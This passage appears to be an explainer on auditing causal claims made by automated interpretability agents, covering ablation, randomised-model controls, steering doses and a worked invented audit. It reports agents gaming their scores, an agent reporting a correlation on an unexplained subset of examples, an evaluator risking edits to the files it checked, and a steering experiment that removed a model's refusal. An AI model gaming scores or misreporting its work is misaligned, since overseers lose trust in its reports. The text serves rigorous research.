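The number of combinations grows quickly with the number of components. GPT-2 small has 10,296 pairs of attention heads, so an agent should test only components it has reason to suspect. Four components give 15 combinations. Ablating more components also disturbs the model more, so the agent should ablate random sets of the same size for comparison.

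Joint ablation also helps when several explanations fit equally well. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) works through an OR circuit like the one described earlier, in which A and B both copy the input. A common test of a circuit ablates everything outside it and checks whether the behaviour survives. A alone, B alone and both together all pass this test perfectly, and choosing the smallest circuit still leaves a tie between A and B. Switching A on when the input is off turns on the model's output, which rules out the explanation that only B matters. The same test on B rules out A alone.

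### Tests on randomised models

The title of *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* refers to a 2009 study in which researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people. Without a correction for multiple tests, the standard analysis found regions that seemed to respond to emotion. The equivalent test for a language model is to replace its learned weights with random ones and repeat the whole analysis. Doing this for N randomised models gives a p-value by the same formula as before.

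The paper tried this with probes, which are small classifiers trained to read a property from activations. Probes on every layer of the language model BERT distinguished positive film reviews from negative ones much better than guessing, but no layer's results differed significantly from those of 100 randomised copies of the model. For parts of speech, only the middle layers' results differed significantly. Much of what the probes detected was already present in the words themselves and survived a pass through random layers.

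These experiments test reading tools. An ablation is harder to test this way, because a randomised GPT-2 can't do the name task and so has no behaviour to lose. The method works better for testing a whole agent. Researchers could give the agent a randomised model without telling it, and any mechanism it reported for a learned skill would almost certainly be false.

A useful check for steering might be to randomise only the layers after the intervention and keep the trained output matrix. If a "joy" vector still made "happiness" more likely, the increase would depend little on anything those layers had learned. This check extends the paper's suggestion to reset single blocks and has not been tried.

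Full randomisation requires one complete analysis per randomised copy, but no new training run. The paper also lists less demanding versions, such as randomly rotating the activations at one layer or shuffling the labels. All of these checks catch only analyses that would report a finding whatever they were given, so an agent that found a real head but misidentified its function would pass.

### What the checks are known to remove

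Raj counted the claims that failed further checks, covering seven behaviours, such as refusal and sycophancy, in four models. For each behaviour and each direction of steering, Raj chose the coefficient that had the largest effect while keeping the loss of accuracy on three general tests within a limit, then tried it on new questions. A claim passed if the behaviour still changed and the loss of accuracy on all three tests stayed within the same limit.

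| Limit on lost accuracy | Claims that survived |
|---|---|
| 1 percentage point | 37.5% |
| 3 percentage points | 72.7% |
| 5 percentage points | 76.8% |

Between 23% and 63% of the claims therefore failed on new questions. These were claims that a setting works with an acceptable loss of accuracy, not claims about mechanism. Most of the failures probably came from lost accuracy, since the effects on behaviour hardly changed between the old and new questions (rank correlation 0.945).

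The strictest limit also rejects some harmless settings, because it applies to the lower end of a confidence interval. Suppose steering changes 6% of the answers on a test of 1,500 questions, half from wrong to right and half from right to wrong. Accuracy stays the same, but the lower end of the interval for the change in accuracy falls just below −1 point, so the setting fails.

Raj's vectors did much better than three controls: random directions, vectors built from shuffled labels, and directions matched by KL divergence. Those controls would therefore have ruled out few of the claims. In the hazard study, however, random controls undercut both the concept steering and the weak steering at layer 23. A control rules out more claims when more of them are wrong, so neither result shows how many claims these controls would rule out in general.

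Mirrored prompts, swapped labels and randomised models have also overturned apparent findings, but only in the few settings described above. The case for dose-response curves, frozen scales and joint ablation rests on argument and single examples. Rushing and Nanda measured how often an ablation shortens the residual stream, and Vaidvanathan and colleagues measured how far noising and denoising disagree. These problems are evidently real, but neither study counted how many wrong conclusions a check would have prevented.

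No intervention can correct a report that claims more than its results support. Joshi and colleagues had AI models compare up to 186 claims from interpretability papers with the methods behind them. Each model rated between 34% and 51% of the claims as stronger than the method could support, though agreement between raters was only modest. The accompanying checklist flags phrases such as "the circuit" where nobody tested an alternative, and an agent can apply it without running the model being studied.

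## How is an agent's causal claim audited from start to finish?

An audit tests each part of an agent's conclusion separately, because one part can fail while another holds. The example below is invented, including every figure in it. An agent is studying why a language model sometimes hedges, for instance by starting an answer with "I'm not certain, but". It reports:

> A direction at layer 14 encodes the model's uncertainty. Head L13H5 writes this direction, which makes the model hedge.

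The agent has two main results. Steering with the direction raised the share of hedged answers from 10% to 70% on 100 questions about when famous composers were born, which the model usually answers plainly. Zeroing L13H5 (head 5 in layer 13) cut the share from 40% to 15% on 100 questions about when obscure composers were born.

### The direction

The agent recorded only a coefficient, which the auditor converts to a relative dose of 1.8. If the vector is at right angles to the activation, this doubles the activation's length and turns it by 61°, which probably takes it well outside its natural range. At a dose of 0.3, the model hedges in 16% of its answers.

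The drop from 70% to 16% at a sixth of the dose doesn't count against the claim, because it is what we would expect if the effect on the odds of hedging builds up steadily. The full dose raises hedging from 10% to 70%, which multiplies the odds by 21. A sixth of the dose should then multiply them by the sixth root of 21, about 1.66, which gives 16%. But a rise of 6 points on 100 questions has a margin of about 9 points either way, so the small dose may have done nothing. About 1,000 questions would narrow the margin to 3 points.

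The random directions are more informative. At a dose of 1.8, 20 of 99 raised hedging to at least 70%, so p = 0.21. The agent's vector did make the model hedge, but many other vectors of that length would too, so the claim that this one encodes uncertainty has no support. It could still be true. To support it, the agent would have to show that the direction raises hedging more than random ones do at a small dose.

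These controls took 9,900 runs, but the auditor could have started with 19 random directions instead of 99. If a fifth of random directions match an effect, the chance that none of the 19 does is only about 1%, and a single match raises p to 0.10. Rejecting a claim early can't make a false claim pass, so the auditor needs the other 80 directions only if the claim passes the test with the first 19.

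### The head

When the agent replaces the head's output with its mean instead of zero, hedging falls only from 40% to 36%. The agent didn't note which prompts it averaged over, so this result has at least two possible explanations. The head could supply something constant, which zeroing removes and the mean preserves. But if the agent averaged over the same obscure composers, the mean would also preserve any signal of uncertainty the head usually produces for them, and the small drop would be no evidence against the head. An average over famous composers would have been a better test.

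The auditor also zeroes 50 other heads, one at a time. For 11 of them, this reduces hedging at least as much as zeroing L13H5 does (p = 0.24). This is evidence against a special role for L13H5, but some of those 11 heads may take part in the same computation, so L13H5's role remains undecided.

Even a clear result would not have shown that the head writes the direction. To show that, the agent would have to measure how far the head's output points along the direction and check whether this is greater for obscure composers than for famous ones. The agent has little reason to do this until the direction's meaning is established.

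### The position

The agent's log also contains a patching experiment that the agent left out of its report. The agent searched over 20 pairs of questions that differed only in the composer's name, and the last token of the name stood out. The auditor repeats the patch on 200 new pairs. Replacing the residual stream at that token in layer 14 with its value from the question about the famous composer cuts hedging from 40% to 12%, a fall far larger than the margin of about 8 points. The reverse patch raises hedging on the famous composers from 10% to 35%.

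Patches at random positions later in the question leave hedging at 38%. Patches before the name would not be a useful test. The two questions are identical up to the name, and this kind of model processes text from left to right, so the activations there are also identical and patching them changes nothing.

This result holds up, but it supports a weaker claim than the agent's. The patch may have transferred the composer's identity rather than a representation of uncertainty. The auditor can check this by reading the answers. If the model now gives the famous composer's birth year, it has stopped hedging because it is in effect answering a different question. The result also doesn't single out layer 14, since the residual stream could carry the same information through several layers.

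### The corrected conclusion

The agent's conclusion should now read:

> On questions about composers' birth years, the residual stream at the last token of the name in layer 14 carries information that affects whether the model hedges. Patching it from a matched question changed hedging in both directions, and patching random later positions did not. The information may be the composer's identity rather than uncertainty. Steering with the proposed direction at a relative dose of 1.8 increased hedging, but 20 of 99 random directions increased it as much. The role of L13H5 is undecided.

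This version is longer and less exciting, but another researcher could build on it. It also keeps the two weaker results, so nobody has to repeat them to learn that they failed.

### Controls that an agent cannot skip

Almost everything the auditor did was routine, so the agent's tools could have done much of it automatically. Most current systems rely on instructions instead. Haklay and colleagues label patching "CRITICAL" in their agent's prompt and tell the agent that it "MUST" run patching experiments. Barez, in *Automated Interpretability-Driven Model Auditing and Control*, suggests showing an agent examples in which it always estimates side effects after an intervention. An agent can ignore either, and Claude Code intervened in only about half of its investigations when nothing required it to.

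A stricter tool would refuse to report an effect without its controls. It would also refuse to run without a stated dose or baseline, including the prompts behind any mean. For the invented steering experiment, it might return this record:

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Prompts | 100 questions about famous composers |
| Relative dose | 1.8 |
| Failure condition, fixed before the run | p above 0.05 against 99 random directions |
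| Hedged answers without steering | 10% |
| Hedged answers with the agent's vector | 70% |
| Random directions that reach 70% | 20 of 99 |
| Outcome | Failed (p = 0.21) |
| Layers tried so far for this claim | 12 |

The steering score in SAEScientist-Bench already includes a random control, and the judge rates the outputs without knowing which is which. Tan and colleagues didn't show this comparison to their agents, but a similar tool could. It should return the ratings as well as the score. If a feature were rated 1 out of 4 and the random direction 3, the score would be −50, which the benchmark raises to 0, the same score as a feature that does nothing. An agent should be able to see that the random direction was rated higher than its feature.

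Such a tool works only if the agent can't bypass it. Many agents can write and run their own code, which lets them intervene without controls. A simple remedy is to accept a causal claim in the final report only if it cites a record that the tool produced. The agent still has to justify its choice of controls, because the automatic ones may be wrong for the claim. For example, random directions are the wrong control when the target is fluent Portuguese.

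### Deciding beforehand what would count as failure

If the agent in the example had written "the claim fails if hedging does not rise", its claim would have passed. A failure condition therefore has to cover the most likely artifact as well as the absence of an effect. Setting the condition before the run stops the agent from loosening it afterwards.

InterpAgent, the system in *Automated Interpretability and Feature Discovery in Language Models with Agents*, shows what can happen without one. It writes competing descriptions of an SAE feature, tests them on new prompts and revises them. It then ranks them on seven metrics:

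- how well another model can use the description to pick out texts that activate the feature
- whether the description matches randomly highlighted tokens in those texts
- how much better the description fits activating texts than other texts
- how much closer its wording is to activating texts, according to a text-embedding model
- the p-value for the difference in activation between texts that should and shouldn't activate the feature
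- the size of that difference in standard deviations
- a language model's overall rating of the description

All seven metrics concern what activates the feature or how well the description fits the texts that activate it, and none measures what the feature does to the output. InterpAgent can steer with a feature, but the result doesn't affect the ranking by default. A description could therefore rank first on all seven metrics without any evidence for a causal claim.

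The ranking averages each description's place on the seven metrics, so a description can fail one test badly and still do well overall. For one revised description of a feature for informal French, the texts that should have activated the feature activated it 0.72 standard deviations less than the controls did. The description still ranked above the original label, though a fixed failure condition would have eliminated it.

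The paper's main evidence for revision is how often a revised description came first:

| Model running InterpAgent | Features | Original label first | A revised description first |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 1,600 | 36.6% | 63.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 300 | 20.8% | 79.2% |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 60 | 16.7% | 83.3% |

These win rates alone can't show that revision helped, because each original label competed against up to four revised descriptions. If all five were equally good and varied independently, a revised one would come first 80% of the time. Gemini and Claude performed at about that level, and GPT-4o mini did worse. The 80% baseline may be too high, because four near-identical revisions don't amount to four separate chances of winning. Comparing the original label with only the final revision would have been a fairer test.

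In InterpAgent's one causal case study of safety behaviour, the agent found a feature related to hazardous content and steered Gemma-2-2B-it against it with a coefficient of −50. The model then no longer refused a dangerous request. It still answered harmless requests normally and refused an unrelated illicit one, which are useful checks for general damage. But the paper shows the loss of refusal on only one prompt and doesn't report a relative dose or a comparison with random directions. It also withholds the feature's identity for safety reasons, so outsiders can't easily add the missing controls.

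### Agents do what the score rewards

An agent may also leave a good tool unused. Parkhamchuk and Payne gave their agent tools to test hypotheses, look for counterexamples and steer the model. They then compared it with Delphi, a widely used program that shows a language model texts that activate a feature and prompts it to describe the feature. They scored explanations of 27 features from Gemma-2-2B on detection and fuzzing. Detection measures whether a language model can use the explanation to predict which sentences activate the feature, and fuzzing does the same for individual tokens.

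| Source of the explanation | Detection | Fuzzing | Average of all three scores | Features on which it scored best |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Delphi | 85.1% | 78.8% | 83.8% | 13 |
| Agent | 80.9% | 76.5% | 81.6% | 13 |
| Human experts | 58.0% | 58.9% | 67.6% | 1 |

The third score, based on text embeddings, hardly differed between them. The agent, which cost $0.39 to $1.70 per feature, therefore only matched a program that runs no experiments.

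The experts' low scores suggest that the scoring is part of the problem. The scorer had trouble applying their explanations, which covered edge cases and effects on the output. For a feature that anticipates words related to applications, an expert described this effect and got 55% on detection, while Delphi described only the input texts and got 85.5%. Parkhamchuk and Payne estimate that about 15% of features are best explained by their effect on the output, and say that all the automated methods get these wrong.

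The agent had a steering tool for such features but rarely used it, because steering results did not raise its score. In one investigation, it rephrased its explanation 45 times in pursuit of a 2% improvement. A simple script that tried several styles of explanation and kept the highest-scoring one beat both the agent and Delphi. Adding controls to a tool will achieve little if the agent has no reason to call it, so the score for a causal claim has to depend on a causal test.

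### Keeping failed runs visible

The last row of the steering record matters because the agent had tried 12 layers. A Bonferroni correction lowers the threshold for p from 0.05 to about 0.004, which no result with 99 controls can reach. Someone who saw only the run at layer 14 would not know the correction was needed. Agents do search this widely. In SAEScientist-Bench, Claude Opus 5 directly compared an average of 80 candidate features per investigation before submitting one, and Claude Sonnet 5 compared about 14.

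InterpAgent keeps a fairly good record. For each feature, it saves every version of the description, the test results and the criticism that led to each revision. When a feature doesn't fit the topic under study, it saves a file explaining the rejection. But it also has an option, off by default, to delete such features from its results tables. With this option on, someone who read only the tables would think every feature in the search was relevant.

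A record also has to identify the examples used to calculate each result. Bai and colleagues describe an agent that reported a correlation of 0.66 between the outputs of its proposed circuit and those of the full model. Their evaluator got 0.72 in each of three replications. The agent had used only a subset of the examples and hadn't explained how it chose them. Leaving out the other examples made its circuit look worse, but it could as easily have hidden the circuit's failures.

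The auditor needs limits too. In early versions, Bai and colleagues' evaluator risked modifying the files it was meant to check, so the researchers restricted its access and monitored the files with version control. They also hid the original report from the agent that repeated the experiments, so that it couldn't copy the expected results, and had another agent compare the new results with the report.

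In *Make Mechanistic Interpretability Auditable*, Lan, Oozeer and colleagues (2026) propose linking every claim to the experiments and assumptions it depends on. If one of these fails, the system would flag all the claims that rest on it. In the invented example, if the direction failed, the system would flag the claim that L13H5 writes it. They also want records to show whether a hypothesis came before or after the result. Their proposal relies on a community platform that they have not yet tested, and they warn that passing a checklist can create a false sense of rigour.

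### Side effects as part of the test

Barez's agenda goes furthest in making the measurement of side effects part of an agent's routine. It describes a planned system in which an expert, such as a doctor, points out a model's mistake and an agent permanently corrects the model. The agent would try several interventions on held-out cases and measure how often each one fixes the mistake and how much it changes related and unrelated abilities. It would then recommend the one that does the least damage, ask the expert to approve it, and log the outcome.

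After the change, further tests would check for general damage and for the old behaviour in a new form. For example, a model that no longer gives too much weight to a patient's age might start relying on the date of birth. Barez would also plant side effects to see whether the tests detect them, and count false alarms on successful corrections. The agenda has no results yet.

The plan would make interventions safer, but fixing a problem by intervening at the place an agent identified doesn't show that the agent identified the right place, though Barez expects the plan to validate explanations this way. In the invented example, the layer-14 direction could satisfy a user who wanted more hedging, but 20 of the random directions would have done so equally well. A successful fix with few side effects supports an effect claim and makes general damage less likely. To show that the agent found the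 right place, the same tests would also have to be run on equally strong interventions elsewhere, and those interventions would have to fail.
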